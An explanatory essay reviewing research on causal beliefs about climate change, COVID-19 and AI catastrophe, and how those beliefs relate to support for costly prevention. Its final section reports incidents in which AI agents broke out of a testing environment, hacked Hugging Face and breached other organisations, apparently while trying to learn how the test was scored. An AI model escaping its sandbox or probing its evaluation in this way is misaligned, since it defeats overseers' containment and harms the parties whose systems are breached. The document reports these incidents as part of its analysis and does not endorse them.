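If people take their causal beliefs from parties, politicians should be more divided over the cause than the public. In *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026) compared 714 politicians with 18,281 citizens in Australia, Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. Each rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that climate change is mostly due to human activity. The table gives the predicted answers of people one standard deviation left and right of the average.

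| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 6.21 | 4.53 |
| Citizens | 5.46 | 4.89 |

The gap between left and right was about three times as large among politicians as among citizens. Right-leaning politicians were also less convinced of a human cause than right-leaning citizens. We would expect this if voters partly adopt the positions politicians take. But people with strong opinions may also be more likely to enter politics, and Kotz and colleagues point out that politicians may state their party's position instead of what they privately think.

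If causal beliefs mostly reflect politics, the link between those beliefs and support should mostly vanish among people with the same politics. In the same study, Kotz and colleagues asked whether respondents would support raising airline ticket prices to reduce emissions. The study's coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.24 between belief in a human cause and support among citizens. When the researchers held left–right position fixed, the coefficient was 0.22. Among politicians, the figure fell from about 0.55 to 0.48.

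So left–right politics explains little of the link, at least among citizens in these countries. A single question about left and right is a crude measure of someone's politics, but this does not change the result much. Even if half of the variation in citizens' answers were random noise, controlling for their true position would only reduce the coefficient to about 0.21.

A more specific political attitude could still be responsible. A left-wing trade unionist might want higher wages and better hospitals but doubt climate science because he resents green taxes. His position on a left–right scale would not show this. The result therefore counts against the idea that general ideology produces both beliefs, but people may still reject the remedy first and then the cause.

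### Why a path analysis can't show direction

Kotz and colleagues also conducted a path analysis, a set of regressions that estimates how much of an association runs through an intermediate variable. They assumed that ideology affects belief in a human cause, and that this belief affects support. Among politicians, a more right-wing position had a coefficient of −0.54 on belief, and belief had a coefficient of 0.48 on support for more expensive air tickets. The product, −0.26, is the indirect association, about two thirds of the total association between ideology and support (−0.39).

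The researchers chose the order of the steps before they did the calculation, so these numbers don't establish that right-wing politicians oppose more expensive tickets mainly because they doubt the human cause. If ideology instead affects support for the policy, and support then affects what politicians say about the cause, the same correlations give a coefficient of −0.39 from ideology to support and about 0.40 from support to belief, so the indirect association is −0.16. An analyst who started from this assumption could report that policy preferences partly explain why right-wing politicians doubt the science.

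The data can't show which version is right. Each version has three paths, so it can exactly reproduce the three correlations among the variables, whatever they are. Adding respondents would make the coefficients more precise but wouldn't show which way the influence runs.

Kotz and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the causal order, and that policy preferences may instead drive the beliefs politicians express if those politicians are mainly defending their party's policy. Cologna and colleagues similarly acknowledge that members of the public who support climate policies may be more likely to blame extreme weather on climate change.

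### Countries where politics matters less

The political view fits some countries much better than others. Spektor, Fasolin and Camargo (2023), in *Climate change beliefs and their correlates in Latin America*, surveyed 5,338 people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru. On average, 93% thought human activity causes climate change. In the seven countries together, people on the left were not significantly more likely than people on the right to think so.

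Only 7% disagreed, which left little disagreement for ideology to explain. Respondents were more divided about the consequences, which about 65% expected to be negative. Left-wing respondents were more pessimistic about them, although the difference was statistically significant in only three of the seven countries. An individualistic outlook was a more consistent predictor of doubt about the consequences.

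People can therefore accept that humans cause climate change without learning it from the left. But because nearly everyone in these countries accepts it, this belief can't explain much of their disagreement about policy. If a Brazilian opposes a carbon tax, the reason is probably something else, such as its cost or her distrust of the people who would collect it.

Cologna and colleagues found that the association between blaming climate change for extreme weather and supporting climate policy was stronger than average in North America, Australia and several European countries, and weaker in Peru and South Africa. They suggest that it was weaker in some Latin American countries because nearly everyone there already blames climate change for extreme weather. The political view's explanation, which may also be true, is that the two opinions go together most closely where parties promote them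 together.

### People who hide their doubts

Surveys of causal belief rely on people saying what they think, but in some places it has become embarrassing to deny that humans affect the climate. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2021) tried to measure hidden doubt in *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism*. They used list experiments, which let people admit to an opinion without anyone knowing that they hold it.

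In February 2018, 3,640 Americans and 3,620 Germans took part in a survey. Half of them saw four statements about other political issues and said how many they agreed with, but not which ones. The other half saw the same four statements and a fifth, which said that humans do not cause climate change. If the second group agreed with 0.2 more statements on average, about 20% of people must agree with the fifth.

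In the United States, 15% denied any human role when asked directly, but the list experiment estimated 23%. In Germany, the direct figure was 4%, and the list estimate was about three times as high. Among the richest fifth of Americans, 12% denied a human role when asked directly, but the list estimate was about 40%.

The national estimates are shaky. The American gap of about 8 points could be anywhere from almost zero to 15. The method also failed one of its checks in both countries. People who had openly denied a human role should all have agreed with the fifth statement, so adding it should have raised their average count by exactly one, but it did not. This problem did not appear in some smaller groups, including rich Americans and German conservatives. The wording may also explain part of the gap, because someone who thinks humans play a very small part might agree with the statement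 on the list without choosing the strictest answer to the direct question.

Hidden doubt could make the link between causal beliefs and support look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented support figures, that 60% of Americans who accept a human role support a tax and 20% of those who deny it do, a gap of 40 points. Out of 100 people, 77 accept a human role, 15 openly deny it, and 8 privately deny it but say they accept it. If those 8 answer honestly about the tax, support among the 85 who say they accept a human role is about 56%, and the gap shrinks to 36 points. But people who hide their doubts to make a good impression may also falsely say they support the tax. If all 8 do so, support among the 85 rises to about 64%, and the gap grows to 44 points.

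This error is fairly small compared with the association. It matters more when a government uses a survey to predict the result of a coming vote, because voters who are too embarrassed to tell a pollster their doubts can still act on them when they vote.

### Changing the belief

Experiments that change people's beliefs can show the direction of causation, which these surveys can't. Researchers most often do this by telling people how many scientists agree that humans cause climate change, since most people underestimate the number.

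In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested consensus messages on 10,527 people, mostly recruited through social media and mailing lists. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read the same message and also that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. The participants then read about a science-fiction film as a distraction before answering questions about the climate.

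The table shows the effect of the 97% message compared with the message about teeth. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations.

| What the researchers measured | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many climate scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
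| Worry about it | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

Participants learned what scientists think, but this changed their own beliefs only slightly and had no clear effect on support. Also telling them that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference to worry or support.

This result is consistent with the theory that belief in a human cause makes people support action, because the effect on support should have been tiny even if the theory is correct. Among the citizens in Kotz's survey, a one-standard-deviation difference in belief went with a difference of 0.22 to 0.25 standard deviations in support for a policy. If that whole association were causal, a message that strengthens the belief by 0.10 standard deviations should raise support by about 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.025 standard deviations. Većkalov and colleagues estimated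 0.02. Even with Shreedhar's coefficient of 0.44, the expected effect would be only 0.044, which is well within the confidence interval.

The interval also includes zero, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the belief matters. The researchers would have needed about 25,000 people in each group, instead of 3,500, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025. They also describe the evidence against an effect on support as weak, because the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had the small effect they expected.

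Pooling many experiments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which combine earlier studies. Telling people about the consensus improved their estimates of it by about 0.56 standard deviations and raised their own belief and worry by roughly 0.1. One of the meta-analyses, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action, though some individual studies, mostly American, have found an effect.

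The message also didn't mention any remedies, so someone who thinks the warming can't be stopped could believe the message completely and still see no point in a tax. But if people respond to the human cause itself, as in the outrage effect, the message should have increased support even without a remedy.

The measure of support was only whether participants thought society should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, with no mention of cost. Many participants were educated city-dwellers who may already have wanted more action, leaving little room for their support to increase.

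Right-leaning participants corrected their estimates of the consensus at least as much as left-leaning participants did, and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected theirs more than people who trusted them. Much of the reason is that right-leaning and distrustful participants had started further from the truth. Still, these results contradict the strongest form of the political view, in which people ignore or resist any fact that their side dislikes. Politics did seem to have some influence, since a left-leaning person was likely to move further than a right-leaning person who had started with the same estimate of 75%. Accepting that most scientists hold an opinion is also easier than adopting it.

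### Better messages and real donations

A stronger message might have a clearer effect on support. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

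According to ScienceUpFirst's short research summary, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the most successful messaging stressed the scientific consensus on human causation and warned readers about fake debates intended to undermine it. So the messages that emphasised a human cause were among the most persuasive of the ten, but they did not lead people to give more money.

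This result has limits similar to the 27-country test's. If a message changes attitudes by a few points, its effect on donations may be too small to detect. As in the river town, someone who refuses to donate may still support a tax. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that messages alone are unlikely to change costly behaviour, which seems right for short messages.

In the main study by Voelkel's team, which included Campbell and Kay, persuasiveness varied little between Republicans and Democrats. This result fits poorly with theories that predict a message works mainly on the party it suits, and it suggests caution about the 33-point gap in Campbell and Kay's 2014 experiment. Before the main study, the team repeated earlier research on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that the strategies persuade anyone. Small experiments that become famous often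 overstate an effect, because striking results attract attention even when they are due to chance.

Sceptics respond in much the same way. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 Americans who doubted climate change each read one newspaper article, either about climate change or about something else. The climate articles strengthened their belief that the problem is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, but an overall index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation rose by only 0.072. If the index is a simple average of the four, the other three rose by an average of about 0.02. The belief was about urgency, not specifically about cause, but again it changed much more than the policy support and actions that would follow from it.

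### Is one message a fair test?

People who think that causal beliefs matter can reply that reading one sentence is very different from holding a belief for years. A woman who has long thought that humans are warming the planet may have chosen her newspaper, her friends and her party partly for that reason, and she gets further reasons to support action from each of them. Participants in the 27-country test typically finished the survey in about six minutes, so they had little time to think about what a human cause implies for taxes or air travel.

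In Kotz's figures for citizens, each extra point of belief in a human cause, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.27 points greater support for more expensive air tickets. If that association is entirely causal, someone who changed their mind completely, moving from 2 to 6 on the belief scale, would become about 1.1 points more supportive, which could turn mild opposition into mild support. The 97% message, by contrast, would move the average person's belief by about 0.16 points and their support by about 0.04, if answers in the two surveys vary by similar amounts.

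The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any disappointing experiment on a weak message. It is also of little help to a government that wants to win a vote next year, because lifelong beliefs may influence support, but leaflets and advertisements cannot create them.

Panel studies, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, would be a better test of lasting beliefs, and Cologna and colleagues call for them. If people who come to accept that humans cause climate change in one year support climate policy more the next, the belief probably came first. If support usually changes first, people are more likely to be adjusting their view of the cause to match. Researchers would also need to record what party leaders said between interviews, because a new party position could change both opinions, one slightly later than the other.

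The most informative case would be a party whose leaders begin to accept that humans cause climate change but still oppose carbon taxes. If causal beliefs drive support, the party's followers should gradually become more willing to pay the tax as they accept the human cause. If people follow their party, they should accept the human cause and keep opposing the tax.

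## Whether the link survives high costs and coercion

People can tell a pollster that humans are warming the climate, and that society should do something about it, with little or no sacrifice. Most of the climate research measured only this kind of agreement, and in the large American test of climate messages, none of the ten strategies raised donations. Beliefs about causes might therefore affect only opinions that require little sacrifice. The coronavirus pandemic allows a harder test, because in 2020 governments asked people to give up work, social contact and freedom of movement while the origin of the virus was still in dispute.

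### A man-made virus or a hoax

Imhoff and Lamberty (2020), in *A Bioweapon or a Hoax?*, separated the belief that the pandemic was a hoax, meaning that experts exaggerated a fairly harmless illness for their own benefit, from the belief that somebody had created the virus on purpose. These two conspiracy beliefs contradict each other, but people who held one tended to hold the other (correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.69).

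The psychologists surveyed 220 Americans between 20 and 23 March 2020, then another 288 Americans and 298 British people on 25 March. They asked about two kinds of behaviour. Containment, which included washing hands, avoiding crowds and staying at home, also protects other people. "Self-centered prepping" included buying weapons, storing petrol, withdrawing cash and using alternative remedies. The table shows the difference in each kind of behaviour, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point of one belief when the other is held fixed.

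| Sample | Containment, per point of hoax belief | Containment, per point of man-made belief | Prepping, per point of hoax belief | Prepping, per point of man-made belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, first survey | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| US, second survey | −0.45 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| UK | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

People who believed the virus was a hoax did less to contain it. Believing that it was man-made had no clear association with containment in any sample, and was not associated with feeling more threatened. It was associated with more prepping, which costs money. So people who believed this were willing to bear some costs, but they spent the money on protecting themselves, and stocking up on supplies such as petrol does not help stop an epidemic.

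In the second American survey, people who thought the virus was man-made reported less containment on average (a correlation of −0.31), because many of them also thought it was a hoax. If the survey had asked only about a man-made origin, researchers could not have held the hoax belief fixed and could easily have attributed the lower containment to the wrong belief.

Imhoff and Lamberty also have some evidence on coercion. The British government announced a lockdown just before their UK survey, so they added six questions about whether people intended to break the rules, for example by meeting friends in public places. Each extra point of hoax belief was associated with 0.20 points more intention to break them. For belief in a man-made virus, the figure was −0.05, which could easily be due to chance. People's readiness to obey apparently depended on whether they thought the danger was real,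 not on who had caused it. But people who intend to obey a lockdown may still oppose it and vote against the government that imposed it.

The scale for man-made origin is also a poor measure of belief in a human cause. Two of its three statements describe evil plots, one to reduce the population and the other to rule the world. Someone who thought a careless technician had let the virus escape would reject both. The results therefore concern people who suspect a conspiracy, and they have a special reason to rely on themselves instead of the authorities.

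Dolan (2020), in *Conspiracies about COVID-19 being a bioweapon linked to reduced social distancing*, reports on a study that found that Americans who believed the virus was bioengineered became less likely to keep their distance from others as time passed. Surveys from a single week of March would miss such a change.

### Preventing, punishing and making the culprit pay

Someone who thinks humans caused a disaster may want to prevent another one, punish the culprit, or make the culprit pay for the damage. In the river town, the council could buy the hills and replant them, which would cost Anna money. A court could send the owner of the logging company to prison, or the company could compensate families whose homes flood, and neither would cost her anything.

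Punishment and compensation can also deter companies from causing disasters. But they don't help with hillsides that are already bare, and a catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave no courts to impose them. For dangers on that scale, wanting to see the guilty suffer is useful only if it makes people support prevention.

Bolsen and Palm (2020), in *Framing the Origins of Covid-19*, asked about penalties and prevention separately. Between 29 April and 3 May 2020, they randomly assigned 1,071 Americans to read one of three articles or nothing. One article said that the virus had jumped from animals to humans, one said that it had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and one presented both accounts. The animal article weakened belief in a laboratory origin by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, and the laboratory article strengthened it by 0.40. Belief in a laboratory origin was 0.24 points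 higher among people who read both accounts than among people who read nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bolsen and Palm measured support for penalising China by asking whether it should bear the costs of the outbreak and whether governments should be able to sue it for information. Each extra point of belief in a laboratory origin was associated with 0.63 points more support for penalising China and 0.22 points less support for US government spending on preventive research into coronaviruses that spread from animals.

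The programme in the second result suits only one of the two causes, so the result doesn't show that people who blame a laboratory care less about prevention. Someone who thinks the virus escaped from a laboratory that studied animal coronaviruses may expect further research of this kind to cause the next pandemic. That person would then have a low or even negative e for research funding, but might have a high e for laboratory inspections, which Bolsen and Palm did not ask about. To compare people who disagree about a cause, researchers need to offer each group a remedy that fits its belief.

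The policy results are also correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs, and someone who already distrusted China may have been more willing both to believe the laboratory account and to demand money. If belief causes the whole difference, the laboratory article should have raised support for penalties by about 0.25 points on the seven-point scale (0.40 × 0.63). Respondents also did not have to give anything up to support the penalties.

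Bolsen and Palm also report that reading the laboratory account made people consider masks, hand-washing and distancing less necessary. However, their coefficients are positive (0.26 for the laboratory article and 0.21 for the article with both accounts), and they say that higher scores mean more necessary. Either they described the scale backwards or the articles had the opposite effect, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

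### Restrictions on virus research

Belief in a laboratory origin has since become common in the United States. America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* cites a YouGov poll in which 66% thought this origin definitely or probably true, including 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The organisation argues that this belief makes Americans more likely to support a ban on "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The poll figures do not test this prediction.

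Many voters may not know what such a ban would prohibit. In a May 2026 poll of 1,060 likely US voters, reported in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026), 38% said they were very or somewhat familiar with gain-of-function research, and 55% said they were not very or not at all familiar with it. The second group may have firm views about who caused the pandemic, but they can hardly have weighed what society would lose if the research stopped.

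In early May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction*, an essay highly critical of the order, argues that beliefs about the origin of COVID-19 motivated both the order and cuts to science funding. If so, blaming humans can lead quite directly to a policy intended to stop a disaster from recurring. But the immediate burden falls mostly on scientists. A voter who supports the ban may lose some future medical benefit, which is easy to overlook, but she keeps her money and freedom of movement. Her support is therefore weak evidence that she would accept a tax for vaccine factories or another lockdown.

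There appears to be little or no research on whether the link survives high costs and coercion. Pollsters regularly ask Americans where the virus came from and whom they distrust, but it is hard to find published surveys that connect the answers with what respondents would personally give up for pandemic preparedness.

### Why people who blame others may refuse to pay

If a catastrophe has a human cause, the people responsible might be made to pay instead of taxpayers. Anna values the replanting at $450 and the tax is $400, so she gains $50 if the tax passes. Suppose she hears that, if the tax fails, there is a 25% chance that a court will make the loggers pay for the same replanting. Waiting is then worth 25% of $450, or about $112, so she should vote against the tax even though she thinks the replanting is worth more than it costs. Any chance above 11% would change her vote. Ben has no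 such reason to wait, because he blames the rain and nobody else could be made to pay.

People may also refuse because paying seems unfair, even if they have no hope that the culprit will pay. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes laboratory games in which players seem to have lost real money because of such resentment.

In one game, groups of six students at Stony Brook University in New York first took money from a common fund, up to $4 each per round. The more a group took, the more likely a simulated disaster became and the more it would cost to prevent. The group then had to contribute about 53% of its money to prevent it. If it fell short, it faced up to a 92% chance of losing whatever it had left. Three players could take money for ten rounds and the other three only for the last five, much as rich countries began burning fossil fuels before poor ones.

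The early starters contributed 55% of their money and the late starters 42%. One late starter decided to contribute nothing and explained that those who had taken more "should contribute more because I started with a disadvantage". Only 4 of the 12 groups prevented the disaster. When the researchers repeated the game at a university in Shanghai, early starters contributed 55% and late starters 40%.

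The late starters faced the same danger as everyone else in their group, so their lower contributions are fairly good evidence that a sense of unfairness can make people pay less. But they also had less money and may have felt less able to spare it.

### Paying for a disaster of one's own making

The same games include a rare comparison in which prevention is expensive and only the cause varies. For each group that had created its own disaster, Andrews and colleagues recruited another group and gave its members the same sums of money, bill and risk, but left out the stage where players took money from the fund. They did this for the game with early and late starters and for a version in which all six players had ten rounds.

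| Game | Share contributed, disaster self-created | Share contributed, disaster given | Groups that prevented it, self-created | Groups that prevented it, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players start together | 52% | 54% | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Early and late starters | 49% | 52% | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Guilt did not appear to make people pay more. Groups that had caused their own disaster contributed two or three percentage points less than the others, and only 11 of 24 prevented the disaster, compared with 22 of 24 of the other groups. The gap in success was much larger than the gap in contributions because a group that fell just short of the required sum failed just as surely as one that gave very little. The games are therefore some evidence that causing a disaster doesn't make people much more generous, and weaker evidence that it makes them less generous.

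The comparison has weaknesses. Players who had taken money over ten rounds knew how greedy the rest of their group had been and may have trusted them less. They may also have felt that they had earned their money, whereas players in the comparison group were given theirs. In the two-player online game, by contrast, players who learned they had helped cause a loss became more cautious. One difference is that each of them could prevent a man-made loss alone, while a group of six could argue about who was to blame for the disaster and who should pay for it.

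Blaming someone else does not always stop people from paying. In a later version, some groups passed the disaster they created on to another group. Of the 24 groups, 22 paid enough to prevent the disaster they faced, whether they or another group had created it. Andrews and colleagues suspected that the players had too much to lose. Each had a separate account that the disaster could wipe out but that they could not spend on prevention, so prevention cost little compared with the money at risk. When p × L × e is much larger than c, resentment is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

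How researchers describe the blame may also matter. *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors* (2016) reports three experiments in which emphasising people's collective responsibility for causing climate change increased donations, by about 7% among members of environmental groups. This contradicts the common assumption that people give more when they feel personally responsible. However, humans were responsible in either case, so the experiments don't show that people give more for a man-made danger than for a natural one.

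People sometimes blame a catastrophe on the same officials who would collect the money for prevention. Another game in *Climate Games* suggests how this might reduce support, although nobody in the game had caused the danger. Four players had to fund a levee without knowing its price, and a leader who knew the price could tell them the truth or lie. In one version the leader could keep a quarter of any excess contributions. When leaders claimed the highest possible price, 20% of players in this version believed them, compared with 32% when the leader had nothing to gain. The proportion who contributed their full share was 51%, compared with 61%. A citizen who thinks her government caused an epidemic, or lied about it, may be similarly suspicious when it asks for money to prevent the next one.

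### Assuming that expensive disasters need expensive prevention

People may offer more to prevent one disaster than another only because they guess that it costs more to prevent, not because they care more about it. Andrews and Ryan (2022), in *Preferences for Prevention*, call this "cost conflation" and tested it with real money.

University students played in groups of four, each starting with 40 tokens worth 10 cents apiece. A computer randomly chose the penalty, from 1 to 30 tokens, that each player would pay if the group failed to prevent a disaster. It also chose the total that the group needed to contribute. Players knew the penalty but not the required total, and the researchers explained carefully that the two numbers were unrelated. Each player then guessed the total, with a bonus of 5 tokens for a correct guess, and decided how much to contribute.

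When the penalty was larger, players guessed that prevention cost more, and they also contributed more. Some increase in contributions makes sense, because it is worth paying 10 tokens to avoid losing 30 but not to avoid losing 3. But the penalty gave them no reason to change their guesses about the price, and a wrong guess cost them the bonus. Players would have earned more if they had contributed more to preventing small disasters and less to preventing large ones that had cheap solutions.

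This habit could easily mislead a researcher who studies causes. Suppose one group of respondents reads about a natural epidemic and another about an engineered one, and neither is told a price. The first group offers $100 on average and the second $200. The difference could be an outrage effect, but respondents may also imagine that an engineered virus would kill more people and so take a bigger programme to stop. In that case the $200 is partly their estimate of what the programme would cost, and is a weaker measure of how much they value stopping a wrong. Andrews and Ryan varied only the size of the penalty, so it is still unknown whether a human cause leads people to expect a higher price.

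People's assumptions about cost can also hide their concern. Andrews and Ryan provide evidence that emphasising damage too much undermines prevention, because people come to see a disaster as too big to solve. A voter outraged by a man-made danger might reject a programme because she assumes it would be ruinously expensive, and a yes-or-no survey would then record her as indifferent. Researchers can avoid both errors by telling every group the same price, damage and chance that the measure will work.

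### What support without a price can show

Very few experiments seem to vary both the cause of a hazard and the price of preventing it. *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, a study of public support for disaster preparedness, randomly told respondents that a flood-control dam would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. This is a sensible way to test whether price matters, but all the respondents considered floods. The studies of oil spills and other pollution varied the cause, usually without a fixed price.

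A survey that doesn't state a price can either exaggerate the effect of a causal belief or miss it. Suppose the amounts residents would pay for a flood programme are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and learning that humans caused the flooding adds $150 to each amount.

| Tax per household | Support if the cause is natural | Support if the cause is human |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| $400 | 60% | 75% |
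| $1,100 | 0% | 5% |

In this example, the human cause appears to make no difference when the programme is free, because nearly everybody supports a free programme. The cause makes the most difference at a moderate price, when many people are undecided, and very little at a high price. If outrage instead multiplied the amount people would pay, it would matter more at high prices. A researcher would need to ask about several prices to tell the two patterns apart.

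Surveys that don't mention cost can still identify proposals with little chance of success, because people who reject a measure before hearing its cost are unlikely to accept it afterward. They can also show which measures people prefer, provided the measures seem about equally expensive. But respondents who aren't given a price may imagine one, and cost conflation suggests that they will imagine a higher price for preventing a more frightening danger. Even a stated price may mean little to respondents if it is hard to picture. Few of the people Billet and his colleagues asked about spending 10% of US GDP are likely to have worked out their own share.

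Surveys of what people would sacrifice to reduce global catastrophic risks are rarer still. From 2025 to 2028, the US National Science Foundation is funding an Oregon Research Institute project on public views of human extinction. The institute describes the project as the first systematic study of the subject and calls the existing literature "scanty". The planned questions cover opportunity costs, such as whether people would still want action on an extreme danger if it left less for basic needs or for more ordinary hazards. This is closer to a real sacrifice than a question about concern, although respondents would not be giving up their own money directly.

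A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe an epidemic as natural to half the participants and as the result of a laboratory accident to the rest, keep the damage and the remedy the same, and randomly quote a tax of $50 or $1,000. Suppose the laboratory origin raises support by 10 percentage points at the low tax but has no effect at the high one. With about 800 people in each of the four groups, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could test coercion by replacing the two taxes with a week and two months of compulsory isolation.

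## What the public believes about the causes of AI catastrophe

An epidemic can start in nature or in a laboratory, but people build every AI system, so asking whether humans cause the danger from AI would reveal very little. Researchers learn more by asking which people respondents have in mind and whether those people intend harm. A company might rush to release a dangerous system, a criminal or rival state might use AI as a weapon, engineers might make a mistake, or a system might do something harmful that nobody asked it to do.

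A person's belief about what would cause a catastrophe affects what she thinks will help. If she fears criminals, she may want companies to check who their customers are but see no need to slow down AI development. If she fears China, she may want American companies to go faster, because she thinks a slowdown at home would increase the danger. In the formula p × L × e + m − c, her value of e for a slowdown is negative.

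### Misuse or AI acting on its own

Few pollsters ask people to compare these causes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% of US adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running software.) Most of the rest had no opinion.

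CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about the two dangers on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Misuse ranked first in both surveys, but Quinnipiac made people choose one danger, so its results don't show how many worry about both.

Quinnipiac's two options also leave no obvious place for carelessness. Someone who thinks a reckless company will lose control of its agents would probably choose "autonomous AI agents", even though they blame the company. People who fear the Chinese government and people who fear criminals would both have to choose "humans". CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large share of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans,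 but does not rank this fear against the others.

Questions about error also don't distinguish between the causes people have in mind. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll for Reuters in which 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately be unable to control. Respondents could agree because they expect engineers to make mistakes, AI to resist control, or society to handle AI badly.

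In October 2026, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about the risks of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction. But "AI hacking" could mean a criminal using AI to break into a bank or an AI agent breaking in by itself, and the pollsters didn't ask the people who feared extinction how they thought it would happen.

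About half of Americans don't think creating AI is wrong in itself, though some people may object to it however it is used. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 49.5% disagreed that, regardless of the potential benefits, it would be wrong to create AI. Some 46% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it, and 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to. If people who don't object to creating AI want to stop something, it is more likely to be how companies build it or what people do with it.

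### Distrust of AI companies

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that 73% worried the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times).

Advocacy groups report similar results. In late 2025, Demand Progress, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters. Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to "adequately prioritize safety" (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). The distrust dates back to at least 2023, when 82% of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, did not trust the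 companies to regulate themselves (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*).

However, a person can distrust AI companies without thinking they are the main danger. She may think the main danger is terrorists using AI, and that companies won't spend enough to stop them. In Iyengar's terms, she assigns causal responsibility to terrorists and treatment responsibility to the companies.

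Another survey of 2,000 adults by Demand Progress (2025) illustrates how hard it is to separate the two. It found that 59% thought people harmed by faulty recommendations from AI should be able to sue its developers, while 20% thought Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm. Only the second option gave the example of AI that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Respondents may have rejected that option because of the weapon, whatever they think about lawsuits in general.

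The outrage effect probably depends more on anger than on distrust. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But respondents were describing their feelings about the technology. A truck driver who is angry that AI may take his job may not be angry at anyone for endangering humanity, and his anger may not make him willing to pay for safety research.

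### One break-in, three explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) mentions other recent incidents in which agents from major technology companies breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies.

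People can blame such an incident on a badly configured test. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports breaches of this kind by models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. People can also blame the company for rushing. The Straits Times reports that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about the break-in at first, which will look like negligence to anyone who already distrusts the industry.

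People can instead blame the agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. People who read this may decide that the agents had a purpose of their own, and that a better-sealed test would only have hidden the problem.

The table applies Weiner's distinction between lasting and temporary causes to the three explanations. Its entries are conclusions a person could reasonably draw from each explanation, not survey findings.

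| Explanation | Will it happen again? | Remedy it suggests | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badly configured test | Not once engineers have fixed the test | Safer testing environments | The company, and not much |
| A company in a hurry | Yes, as long as companies compete | Inspections, fines and safety standards | Companies, and customers who wait longer or pay more |
| Agents acting on their own | Yes, perhaps more often as agents improve | Slowing or stopping the development of such agents | Everyone who would have benefited from them |

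Only someone who blames the agents or the industry's haste has a reason to support a general slowdown. But more than one explanation can be true, because a hurried company can configure a test badly and an agent can then exploit the mistake. No pollster appears to have asked people which explanation they believe.

### Opinion before and after the incidents

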